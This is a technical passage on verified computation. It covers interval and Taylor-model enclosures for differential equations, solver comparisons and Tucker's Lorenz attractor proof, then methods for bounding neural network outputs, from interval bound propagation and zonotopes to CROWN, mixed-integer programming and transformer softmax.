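Small differences like this determine whether a long calculation succeeds. After ten steps, at t = 1, the true range is [0.474, 0.524]. The mean-value form gives [0.468, 0.531], and plain evaluation gives [0.016, 0.899]. In the eleventh step, the plain enclosure extends below zero, so it now includes negative values, from which every solution of x′ = −x² falls to minus infinity in finite time. At some point before t = 3.5, no box B can pass the Picard check and the program has to stop, even though no solution from the original range comes near zero in that time.

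### Lohner's method

With several state variables, the derivative g′ is a matrix, and multiplying it by a box causes wrapping at every step. One remedy is to store the set as a centre plus A·r, where r is a box and the columns of the matrix A are the edges of a parallelepiped. If T is the matrix of a linear step, the program replaces A with TA, which causes no wrapping. It then multiplies the step's new error by the inverse of TA to express it in the directions of the edges.

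Like absorption in order reduction, this method breaks down when the parallelogram's edges become nearly parallel. If they are (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), an error of up to 0.01 in each coordinate enlarges the parallelogram from 2 units on either side of its centre to 22. Repeated multiplication by T turns the edges towards the direction T stretches most, unless all eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude. Neher and colleagues therefore call this breakdown "a rule rather than an exception".

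Rudolf Lohner's method keeps the edges perpendicular. After each step, it computes a QR decomposition of TA, which factors it into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a triangular matrix R. It then uses Q as the new A and encloses the parallelepiped in a rotated box with edges along the columns of Q. The method sorts the edges by length before the decomposition, so that the longest one lies along an edge of the box. In the example, the rotated box extends about 2.01 units in one direction and 0.011 in the other. Enclosing the set in a new box still enlarges the enclosure somewhat at each step, but the inverse of Q is its transpose, which does not magnify errors much.

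Lohner's method uses rotated boxes, which are convex and so cannot closely enclose a set that bends. An INTLAB example shows this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, a model of predators and prey whose solutions run in closed loops. Starting from a box of side 0.1, awa, a solver that uses convex enclosures, cannot complete one loop of 5.5 time units. INTLAB's Taylor model solver completes it in six seconds, with final ranges of [0.780, 1.182] and [2.929, 3.050]. MATLAB's standard solver, run with default settings from two corners of the box, gave results outside these verified bounds both times, so those results were wrong.

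### Taylor-model flowpipes

A Taylor-model solver keeps the starting values as symbols. The *flowpipe*, an enclosure of the reachable sets over a time interval, then has a polynomial in time and the starting values, plus an error interval, for each state variable at each step. For x′ = −x², keeping x₀ as a symbol, adding one more term to the series, and bounding the resulting polynomial exactly gives about [0.825, 0.992].

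Neher and colleagues work through the system u′ = v, v′ = u² with u(0) = 1 + a and v(0) = −1 + b, where a and b lie in [−0.05, 0.05]. The program starts with these constants as a guess and inserts it into Picard's integral formula. The first insertion gives u = 1 + a − t + bt and v = −1 + b + t + 2at + a²t. After two more insertions, and after dropping terms above the third order, the polynomials no longer change. At t = 0.1, they are

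u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b and v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a².

To verify this approximation, the program guesses an error interval for each variable, adds it to the polynomial, inserts the sum into the integral formula and checks that the result lies within that sum. This is the Picard check again, but around a good approximation instead of a whole box, so the intervals can be tiny. The interval for u is [−0.000051, 0.000079]. INTLAB follows the same system to t = 6 in 31 steps, using polynomials of order 18. By then, the square of starting values has become a long, bent strip, and the Taylor models follow its shape with little excess.

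The error intervals are the weak point because, if the program simply carries them from step to step, they wrap like any other boxes and often grow exponentially. In the example by Neher and colleagues, the interval for u is more than twice as wide by the second step. The developers of COSY, a Taylor model package that originated in beam physics, introduced two remedies that correspond to the two methods for parallelepipeds.

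*Shrink wrapping* absorbs the error intervals into the polynomials. Neher and colleagues take the pair 2 + 4a + ½a² + [−0.2, 0.2] and 1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1], with a and b in [−1, 1]. Multiplying all the non-constant terms by 89/80 enlarges the polynomial set enough to contain the original set with its errors, so the program can drop both intervals. The scale factor depends on the inverse of the polynomials' linear part. If the linear part's directions are nearly parallel, the factor becomes huge, just as the parallelogram did. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) applies shrink wrapping to the physical state only when the error interval has grown large. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives examples that expose a flaw in the original theorem about the scale factor, and proves a corrected version.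 Enclosures that rely on the original theorem alone therefore lack a complete proof.

*Preconditioning* represents the set as a composition of two Taylor models. The right one maps the starting values to intermediate variables, and the left one maps these to the current state. The next integration step uses only the left model, and the solver can choose its linear part, for example as an orthogonal matrix like Lohner's. The range of the right model must stay within the domain of the left one. Neher and colleagues show why by composing a Taylor model of eˣ that is valid only for |x| ≤ 0.69 with one of cos x, whose values reach 1. At x = 0, the result is [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the true value e = 2.718….

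The linear part can be chosen in several ways. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews parallelepiped, QR and curvilinear preconditioning. *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs* (Makino and Berz) also discusses *blunting*, which widens the angles between nearly parallel directions. In INTLAB's measurements, the best choice seems to depend on the problem. On the van der Pol oscillator, an equation for an electrical circuit, QR preconditioning took 9 seconds and gave a final width of 0.019 for the first variable. Shrink wrapping took 20 seconds and gave 0.037, or 34 seconds and 0.021 with blunting. But on the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11 over 23 years, blunted parallelepiped preconditioning gave a much tighter enclosure than QR preconditioning, and three other variants did not reach the end. The blunted run took 1,204 steps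 and over two hours, and the width of the first position coordinate grew from 0.0000001 to 0.0006.

### Step lengths and splitting

Most current solvers choose the step length during the run. A long step inflates the error term or fails the check, while short steps increase the running time and the number of times wrapping can occur. JuliaReach, a Taylor model package written in Julia, estimates a suitable length from the last two coefficients of the time series, since small coefficients mean that the omitted terms are probably small too. If the check then fails, it enlarges the error interval and, if necessary, shortens the step. The estimate does not need to be proved, because the check determines whether the step is valid.

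When the initial set is too wide, the solver can split it, enclose the solutions from each piece and take the union. This helps for the same reason as subdividing the domain of x − x², and the number of pieces likewise grows exponentially with the dimension. Zhang and Yap call existing solvers only partially correct, because their output is an enclosure if they halt, but nobody has proved that they eventually stop splitting sets and shortening time steps. Zhang and Yap's algorithm takes a tolerance ε and provably returns a finite set of boxes that contains the reachable set and extends beyond it by at most ε in each coordinate. It assumes that all solutions exist until the final time, because no known algorithm can decide this in general.

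Their bound on the number of pieces over one unit of time is proportional to (2w·e^μ/ε)ⁿ, where w is the width of the initial box, n is the number of state variables, and μ bounds the rate at which neighbouring solutions separate. Covering only the boundary of the reachable set reduces the dimension by one. This works because distinct solutions never meet, so the surface of the initial box becomes the surface of the reachable set. The solver can therefore follow the box's faces and fill in the interior afterwards. In tests by Zhang and Yap, the smallest box around all their pieces was narrower than the enclosures from the established solvers VNODE-LP and CAPD in all but one comparison, and the advantage grew with the time span. Their program so far uses machine precision, although the theory requires arbitrary precision.

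### Bounding equations

A rival approach avoids carrying sets through time steps. It derives a larger differential equation whose solution consists of a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ for every state variable xᵢ. Villanueva, Houska and Chachuat, in *Unified Framework for the Propagation of Continuous-Time Enclosures for Parametric Nonlinear ODEs*, state the conditions of these *differential inequalities*. If the limits contain all the starting states, they remain valid as long as

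- Lᵢ′ is at most the smallest value of fᵢ on the face of the box [L, U] where xᵢ = Lᵢ, and
- Uᵢ′ is at least the largest value of fᵢ on the face where xᵢ = Uᵢ.

Only the faces of the box matter, because a solution must touch a face before it can leave. When it does, its outward velocity (negative if it is moving inwards) is at most that of the face.

For x′ = −x², the faces are single points, so the conditions hold with L′ = −L² and U′ = −U². Both limits are solutions, so they give the exact range, which is [0.826, 0.991] at t = 0.1. The same holds for larger systems where an increase in one variable never lowers the rate of change of another. In the chain x′ = −x, y′ = x − y, the lower limits together form a solution, as do the upper limits, so the range of every variable is exact.

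*Mixed monotonicity* extends this idea to systems whose variables also inhibit one another. It replaces f with a function d(x, z) that satisfies d(x, x) = f(x). For every j ≠ i, the i-th component of d must not decrease when xⱼ increases and must not increase when zⱼ increases. The bounding equations are then L′ = d(L, U) and U′ = d(U, L). With a formula for d, the solver does not have to search the faces for smallest and largest values.

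These methods give increasingly loose limits for the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x. Since y′ falls as x rises, the lower limit of y depends on the upper limit of x, and the upper limit of y on the lower limit of x. Villanueva and colleagues calculate that the tightest limits these methods can give grow like eᵗ, although the true set only rotates. Axis-aligned boxes approached the same growth as their time steps became shorter. In nonlinear examples, the limits can even blow up in finite time.

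In return, the bounding equation has only 2n variables for a system with n, so six state variables require 12 numbers at any moment, compared with thousands of coefficients for a high-degree Taylor model. But the limits from differential inequalities improve more slowly as the uncertainty shrinks. Villanueva and colleagues show that halving the width of the uncertain inputs reduces the excess by a factor of about 2 for differential inequalities, 4 for a method that carries ellipsoids, and 2^(q+1) for Taylor models of order q. The limits are guaranteed in theory, but Villanueva and colleagues solve their bounding equations with an ordinary numerical integrator, so the computed limits are not verified. Solving the bounding equation with a two-phase solver would verify them but takes more computation.

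### What the solvers do differently

Nedialkov's *VNODE-LP* describes a C++ package that first tries to prove that a unique solution exists and then bounds it. The second phase uses Lohner's method and a Hermite–Obreshkov formula, which combines derivatives from both ends of the step. The package works best when the starting values are known exactly or within very narrow ranges. VSPODE, by Youdong Lin and Mark Stadtherr, is for wider uncertainty. *Probability Bounds Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Process Models* (Enszer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) explains its method, which expands the solution in time as an interval Taylor series but represents the solution's dependence on uncertain parameters and starting values with Taylor models. COSY instead uses polynomials in time and the starting values jointly. Flow* also computes Taylor-model flowpipes, and its main addition is support for hybrid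 systems, which switch between several differential equations.

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, mainly uses zonotopes. In each step it replaces f with its linear approximation around a point, propagates the zonotope through the linear equation, and treats the bounded remainder as an additional unknown input. For stronger nonlinearity, it keeps higher-order terms and switches to non-convex sets. JuliaReach first computes an unverified approximate Taylor solution, then uses the Picard check to prove an interval that encloses its error. DynIbex uses Runge–Kutta schemes, the most common formulas in ordinary solvers, and represents the sets in affine arithmetic. *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, by Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, gives the bound on the truncation error that DynIbex needs to verify its results.

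The developers of several of these programs compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Flow* took part in 2020 (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*) but is not among the six tools of 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives results for seven problems. One is the Laub–Loomis model, which describes enzyme activity with seven variables. Each variable starts within a distance W of a given value, and the solvers must enclose all solutions for 20 units of time.

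| Tool | Seconds for W = 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.1 | Final width of x₄ for W = 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.1 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.003 / 0.019 / 0.031 |
| CORA | 9.3 / 17 / 248 | 0.004 / 0.042 / 0.060 |
| Ariadne | 24 / 99 / 299 | 0.004 / 0.029 / 0.21 |
| DynIbex | 12 / 29 / 1,820 | 0.01 / 0.40 / 2.07 |

With W = 0.01, all four final enclosures are narrower than the initial set, which is 0.02 wide. With W = 0.1, the initial set is 0.2 wide, and DynIbex's final enclosure is ten times as wide as that, even though DynIbex split the initial set 64 times. JuliaReach needed no more time for this set than for the smallest one.

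The gap was larger for two coupled van der Pol oscillators with an uncertain coupling strength. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to prove that the system stays out of an unsafe region, and CORA took 571 seconds. CORA's developers had to split the initial set into 13 parts and place two artificial planes across the flow, so that the computed set could shrink in the direction of motion when it crossed them. Without these measures, they report, the set would "explode in size". DynIbex needed 363 runs and 1,028 seconds for what Geretti and colleagues call a partial worst-case analysis. Ariadne, a C++ library for rigorous computation, did not finish because it would have had to split the set too often.

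JuliaReach was not ahead on every problem, and one of its fast results proves less than those of the other tools. In a traffic scenario, a car has to avoid collisions while disturbances act on its steering and acceleration. JuliaReach finished in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. But JuliaReach does not support disturbances that vary arbitrarily over time, as the scenario allows, so its developers modelled them as unknown constants. A proof for constant disturbances does not cover a gust that changes direction. On a power grid model with 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations, only CORA produced a result, in 299 seconds. Each tool's developers also choose the settings for each problem by hand, so the times depend on their skill as well as on the algorithms. Geretti and colleagues do not rank the tools.

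The stiff test problem is a chemical reaction that H. H. Robertson proposed. The concentrations x, y and z of its three species start at exactly (1, 0, 0), so any width in the result comes from the computation. In the hardest of three settings, the fast species y settles at about 0.0002 almost immediately, and disturbances to it then decay at a rate of about 4,000. The simple Picard check would therefore allow steps of at most 0.00025. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps to reach t = 40, averaging 0.00012 each. CORA needed only 25,960, probably because its linear approximation already contains the fast decay. JuliaReach still finished sooner, in 217 seconds compared with 310 for CORA, 594 for Ariadne and 6,432 for DynIbex.

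The solvers also had to keep the width of x + y + z at t = 40 below 0.00001. All four did, and JuliaReach's width was more than ten thousand times smaller than CORA's. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential equations, got a width of exactly zero in 0.2 seconds. The three rates of change add up to 0, so the sum is constant whatever the reaction rates are. This proof doesn't bound x, y or z individually, but it illustrates how a known conservation law can replace a long computation.

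### Chaos and the Lorenz attractor

In a chaotic system, even a perfect enclosure becomes wide, because the reachable set itself does. The standard example is the system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

The distance between neighbouring solutions grows on average by a factor of about e^0.9 per unit of time. A calculation with 16 digits therefore loses all of them after about 40 units, and extending it requires both higher precision and more exact starting values. INTLAB followed a box of side 0.003 for 3 units. QR preconditioning took 40 seconds of computing time and gave final widths between 0.016 and 0.045, while shrink wrapping took 152 seconds and gave widths between 0.047 and 0.081. Sample solutions from two corners of the box suggest that most of this growth is the actual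 spread of the solutions.

Verified bounds over short times can still be used to prove facts about chaos over infinite times. In simulations, solutions of the Lorenz equations settle onto a butterfly-shaped set and wander around its two wings without repeating. But simulations lose all accuracy so quickly that they could not rule out that the solutions eventually become periodic. In 1998, Steve Smale's list of mathematical problems for the next century included the question of whether the Lorenz equations really have such a *strange attractor*. In 1999, Warwick Tucker announced a proof that they do, which he published in full in 2002.

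Tucker placed a plane across the flow at z = 27 and covered the relevant part of it with small rectangles. For each rectangle, his program computed an enclosure of all the points where solutions from it next come down through the plane, and it split rectangles whose images grew too large. The enclosures showed that solutions from the covered region always return to it. The program also bounded how the flow turns and stretches small displacements. It verified that the flow carries a certain cone of directions at each starting point into the corresponding cone at the point of arrival, and that displacements in these directions grow in the long run. Nearby solutions therefore keep separating while remaining in a bounded region.

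No step-by-step method can handle every solution near the origin, because the origin is an equilibrium and solutions that pass close to it slow down so much that some take arbitrarily long to leave. Tucker surrounded the origin with a small cube and changed coordinates so that the equations inside are almost linear. He could then bound by hand where solutions leave the cube, and the program continued from there. The program follows each rectangle only until it first returns to the plane, so errors do not keep growing exponentially over many returns. The bounds also have some slack, so Tucker's theorem still holds if the coefficients 10, 28 and 8/3 change slightly.

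## Bounding the output of a neural network layer by layer

Neural networks are easier to bound than differential equations in that they consist of finitely many operations with known formulas, so there is no truncation error. They are still difficult to bound because many of these operations are nonlinear. Each nonlinear operation may require an approximation, and later layers build on all the earlier approximations.

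A *verifier* takes a network N, a set X of inputs and a condition on the output, and checks whether N(x) meets the condition for every x in X. A *sound* verifier answers "yes" only if it has a proof. It may also answer "unknown", or answer "no" and give a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates the condition. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always either proves the condition or finds a counterexample.

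A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and computes a score for each of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The system recommends the advisory with the lowest score. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 such networks with about 13,000 parameters each, and ten properties to check. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives one of these properties. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The inputs form a five-dimensional box,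 and the condition on the output is a single inequality. Because the networks imitate an existing lookup table, one can also require that their advice always agrees with the table.

No such specification exists for images, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore usually check *local robustness*. For a given image x₀ and a small number ε, the network must assign the same class to x₀ and to every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. If c is the class of x₀, then N_c(x) − N_j(x) must be positive for every such x and every other class j.

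Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen image, whereas global robustness compares all pairs of nearby inputs. Every classifier has to switch from one class to another somewhere, so global robustness makes sense only with an exception for inputs the network is unsure about. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two nearby inputs must get the same class whenever the network is confident about both.

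A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to compare the methods:

y = a₁ − 2a₂, where a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x lies in [−1, 1].

Below x = 0, both neurons output 0. From 0 to 0.5, y equals x, and from 0.5 to 1 it equals 1 − x, so the true range is [0, 0.5]. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 0.8.

### Why exact answers are hard

Once we know which ReLU neurons have positive inputs, a ReLU network is an affine map. An exact method could therefore solve a linear program for each combination of positive and negative neuron inputs. The example has four combinations, one of which is impossible. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2·10⁹⁰.

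Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work in the worst case. As Koller and colleagues note, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and undecidable for networks in general. The proof for ReLU networks encodes logical formulas as networks, and the example network supplies one of the parts. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and give the network one input in [0, 1] per variable. The expression

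1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

is 1 if the clause is true, 0 if it is false and never more than 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat. With a = ½, for example, "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a" would both count as true. The network therefore adds up the clause values and subtracts, for every variable, the function y from the example, which on [0, 1] is zero only at the two ends. With m clauses, the output can reach m exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A fast and complete verifier would thus also be a fast method for deciding whether formulas can be satisfied, one of the best-known problems for which nobody has found one.

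### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest sound method is interval arithmetic, which in this field goes by the name *interval bound propagation*. Let l and u be the vectors of lower and upper bounds on a layer's inputs. Split the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. The bounds on z = Wx + b are then

- lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

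and ReLU is applied to both. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, so it works for networks of almost any size.

In the example, a₁ lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], a₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. The output formula then gives [0 − 2·0.5, 1 − 2·0] = [−1, 1]. This interval is four times as wide as the true range and too wide to prove y ≤ 0.8. No input reaches its upper end, because a₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and a₂ = 0 requires x ≤ 0.5.

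### Zonotopes

A zonotope passes through an affine layer exactly, so only the activations need a new rule. A ReLU neuron whose input z has the range [l, u] is *stable* if the range does not cross zero. It then outputs either z or 0, and both are affine. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and the zonotope method replaces its output with a straight line plus an error:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

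Here ε is a new symbol between −1 and 1, so every unstable neuron adds one generator. The rule is sound because the difference ReLU(z) − λz always lies in [0, 2μ]. The difference is 0 at z = 0 and rises in both directions, reaching −λl = 2μ at both ends of the range. Other slopes would also be sound, but they make the difference larger at one end, so this slope gives the narrowest band.

In the example, x = ε₁. The neuron a₁ has l = −1 and u = 1, which gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. For a₂, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.1875. Therefore

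- a₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- a₂ = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
- y = a₁ − 2a₂ = 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃.

The input symbol cancels, and y lies in [−0.5, 0.75]. This proves y ≤ 0.8, although the range is still two and a half times as wide as the true range.

Shared symbols also cancel in the difference between two outputs, as they did for the two thermometers. This helps in verifying robustness, which requires comparing outputs, so Lemesle and colleagues' verifier, PyRAT, adds a final layer that computes these differences.

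Zonotopes can also give looser bounds than intervals. The band for a₁ reaches down to −0.5, although a ReLU neuron never has a negative output. Interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 1]. PyRAT runs both methods and intersects their bounds.

Proving global robustness requires bounding the difference between two runs of the same network. Athavale and colleagues propagate a zonotope for each run and a third for the difference, because subtracting separate bounds would ignore that the inputs are close together. An affine layer Wx + b multiplies the difference by W, and the constant b cancels. At a ReLU layer, their method bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ) directly, where Δ is the difference between the runs before that layer. Earlier verifiers for this property had handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. Their method handles layers of 500 neurons, and networks with six layers of 50.

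Whether zonotopes are worth the extra computation depends on the network's weights. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares them with intervals on recurrent networks, which read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update an internal state at each step. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore acts like a chain of 1,000 similar layers. The paper measures the largest change to a token that each method could certify as harmless, depending on how far back the token was. In GRU and LSTM networks, two older designs, the change that intervals could certify for a token 128 places back was at most a thousandth of the change they could certify for an adjacent token. Zonotopes still certified some change at 1,024 places back in every document, using 19 to 35 times as much computation as intervals, but in GRU networks this change was only 2 to 36 millionths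 of the one certified for an adjacent token.

Intervals did not collapse in two newer designs that update the state with a nonnegative diagonal matrix. This fits the explanation of why the digital filter's interval widths exploded, which was that interval arithmetic in effect replaced every matrix entry with its absolute value. That replacement leaves a nonnegative matrix unchanged, and a diagonal matrix does not mix the coordinates. In one of these designs, the zonotope method certified less than 99% of what intervals certified for nearly half the documents at a distance of 512.

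### Linear bounds traced back to the input

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, keep a lower and an upper linear bound for every neuron instead of one band with parallel sides. They start from the *triangle relaxation*, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u]. For an unstable neuron with input z and output a, it consists of three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ λ(z − l), again with λ = u/(u − l).

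The upper line joins the ends of the graph. Two lines, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, bound the graph from below, but the methods keep only one because a single bound on each side lets them substitute one linear expression into another. The standard choice is the line that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line, which is a ≥ z if u > −l and a ≥ 0 if u < −l.

The program then works backwards from the output, which it writes as a linear function of the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. This gives a linear function of z, the neurons' values before activation, and substituting z = Wa + b turns it into a linear function of a, the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these steps layer by layer leaves a linear function c·x + d of the network's inputs x. If each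 input lies within r of its value in x₀, the largest value of this function is c·x₀ + d + r·(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). For a lower bound, the program swaps the upper and lower lines.

Because the program inserts ranges only at the very end, it keeps the relations between neurons across many layers. In Albarghouthi's example, two neurons have the same nonnegative input x, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, so tracing back gives x − x = 0. However, the lines for each neuron depend on its bounds l and u, which the program usually finds by the same backward calculation, starting from that neuron. The total work therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

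On the two-neuron example, the standard choice of lines gives [−1, 1], the same as intervals and worse than zonotopes. For the upper bound, the program uses the upper line of a₁, which is 0.5(x + 1), and the lower line of a₂, which is 0 because u = 0.5 is less than −l = 1.5. This gives y ≤ 0.5(x + 1), which reaches 1 at x = 1. For the lower bound, the program uses the lower line of a₁ and the upper line of a₂, which is 0.25(x + 1). The lower line of a₁ can be 0 or x, because u = −l makes the two areas equal, and either choice gives −1.

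This happens because the rule picks each neuron's line from that neuron's range, regardless of how the output combines the neurons. Any lower line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound. With α = 0.25 for a₂, the terms in x cancel and the upper bound falls to 0.75. Verifiers therefore often search for good slopes by optimisation. A zonotope's lower slope can't be chosen separately because both sides of its band have slope λ. If the output were a₁ alone, the zonotope would give [−0.5, 1] and the linear bounds would give [0, 1].

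The method is sound but incomplete. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) measures how conservative it is by comparing it with a complete solver on a small ReLU network, where CROWN certified exactly the same size of input change. For a network too complicated for that solver, the paper instead uses a gradient-based attack to search for violations. The true threshold lies between the largest input change that CROWN certifies and the smallest one for which the attack finds a violation.

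### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes cannot close the whole gap. Keeping all three inequalities for both neurons and solving the resulting linear program exactly still gives [−0.5, 0.75]. No method that relaxes each neuron separately with a convex set can do better here, because the triangle is the smallest convex set for a single neuron. This limit is usually called the *convex relaxation barrier*.

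The upper end, 0.75, is too high because the program relaxes the neurons separately. It occurs at x = 0.5 with a₁ = 0.75 and a₂ = 0, although ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. The relaxation allows a₁ = 0.75 because a convex set contains all weighted averages of its points, and (0.5, 0.75) is one quarter of (−1, 0) plus three quarters of (1, 1). The same average for a₂ would be three quarters of 0.5, or 0.375, which would make y equal 0. But with separate relaxations, the program can combine the average for a₁ with the exact value of a₂ at x = 0.5.

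Relaxing both neurons together removes this freedom. The smallest convex set that contains all true triples (x, a₁, a₂) gives exactly [0, 0.5], because a linear function on this set reaches its largest and smallest values at true triples. This set is too hard to compute for large groups of neurons, so verifiers such as MN-BaB relax only small groups jointly. In a deeper network, even a perfect joint relaxation of one layer leaves the final bounds somewhat too wide, because the relaxation also includes averages of true points, and the following layers apply nonlinear functions to them.

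### Exact methods for ReLU networks

Verifiers can avoid the barrier by distinguishing the two cases of each unstable neuron. One way is *mixed-integer programming*, which adds variables restricted to whole numbers to a linear program. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force a = z with z ≥ 0 if δ = 1, and a = 0 with z ≤ 0 if δ = 0. A solver typically begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, and eliminating δ from the constraints then gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the example, the solver would start from [−0.5, 0.75], fix the δ's one after another, and arrive at [0, 0.5]. Tight values of l and u shrink the triangles and show that some neurons are stable and need no δ. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN, therefore computes linear bounds first and uses mixed-integer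 programming only on smaller networks.

Bounding a network's output with hybrid zonotopes also requires solving a mixed-integer program. For a layer of d ReLU neurons, the encoding that Lemesle and colleagues describe adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary ones and 3d equations. The description covers the entire network, so a program can reuse it for several conditions. They report that the approach works only for small networks so far.

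*SMT solving* (satisfiability modulo theories) combines a search through logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. Guy Katz and colleagues adapted it to ReLU networks in 2017 with Reluplex, which they tested on ACAS Xu. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It treats z and a as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if a ≠ ReLU(z) for some neurons. It then repairs these neurons one at a time by changing z or a. If a neuron needs repair repeatedly, Reluplex splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. Many neurons never need a split, which avoids much of the exponential work in favourable cases.

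NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, also uses failed cases to rule out later ones. In the example, a₁ can't be inactive while a₂ is active, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. When NeuralSAT finds such a conflict, it records the conflict as a new logical clause and skips every later case that contains it. In a network with hundreds of neurons, one short clause can rule out a huge number of combinations of active and inactive neurons.

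Exact reachability with star sets splits the set at every unstable neuron into a part with z ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and a part with z ≤ 0, where it sets this coordinate to 0. In the example, the input interval becomes three pieces, [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with the outputs {0}, [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.5]. The number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron, but the method yields the exact output set and, if the condition fails, all the inputs that violate it. Ladner and colleagues describe two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, that start with coarser enclosures and split exactly only when those fail.

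Some other layers can be written using ReLU. For example, image networks often take the maximum of neighbouring values, and max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An older conversion also replaced the last b with ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). This gives the same result, but when b can have either sign, it can add two unstable neurons and so two unnecessary errors.

### Smooth activations

For smooth functions, no finite number of cases makes the network affine, so verifiers rely on relaxations. The zonotope rule carries over with a different slope and error. For the sigmoid function S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on [l, u], PyRAT takes the slope of the straight line between the ends of the graph, s = (S(u) − S(l))/(u − l). It then finds the points z₋ and z₊ where the graph is furthest below and above this line. The enclosure is

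S(z) lies in sz + [S(z₋) − sz₋, S(z₊) − sz₊].

On [−2, 2], this gives 0.190z + [0.459, 0.541], a band only 0.082 high. (The formula in Lemesle and colleagues' paper makes the band half as high, which would miss true values, so it is presumably a misprint.) Since the sigmoid is curved everywhere, every neuron adds a new symbol, even if its inputs have only one sign.

### Products and softmax in transformers

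Transformers contain two operations that take several uncertain quantities at once. Their attention layers compute a query vector and a key vector for every token, both affine functions of the layer's input. The dot product of token i's query and token j's key, divided by a constant, is a score sᵢⱼ. The *softmax* function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for token j is e^(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(sᵢₖ) over all k. The layer then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and outputs the result.

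For a product xy with x in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives one linear bound on each side:

l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ ≤ xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂.

The linear bounds on the product xy follow from the fact that (x − l₁)(y − l₂) and (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) cannot be negative. For x and y in [1, 2], the lower bound is x + y − 1 and the upper bound is 2x + y − 2. At x = y = 1.5, where the product is 2.25, they give a range of 2 to 2.5. Other corners of the box give equally valid planes, and the best one depends on the rest of the network. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) therefore derives families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters, much like the adjustable slopes for ReLU.

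Verifiers can split softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each separately. This reintroduces the dependency problem, because each weight's numerator also appears in its denominator. If two scores each lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts the numerator in [1, e] and the denominator in [2, 2e], so the bounds on the first weight are [0.18, 1.36], although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the equivalent formula 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Each score occurs only once in this formula, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.27, 0.73].

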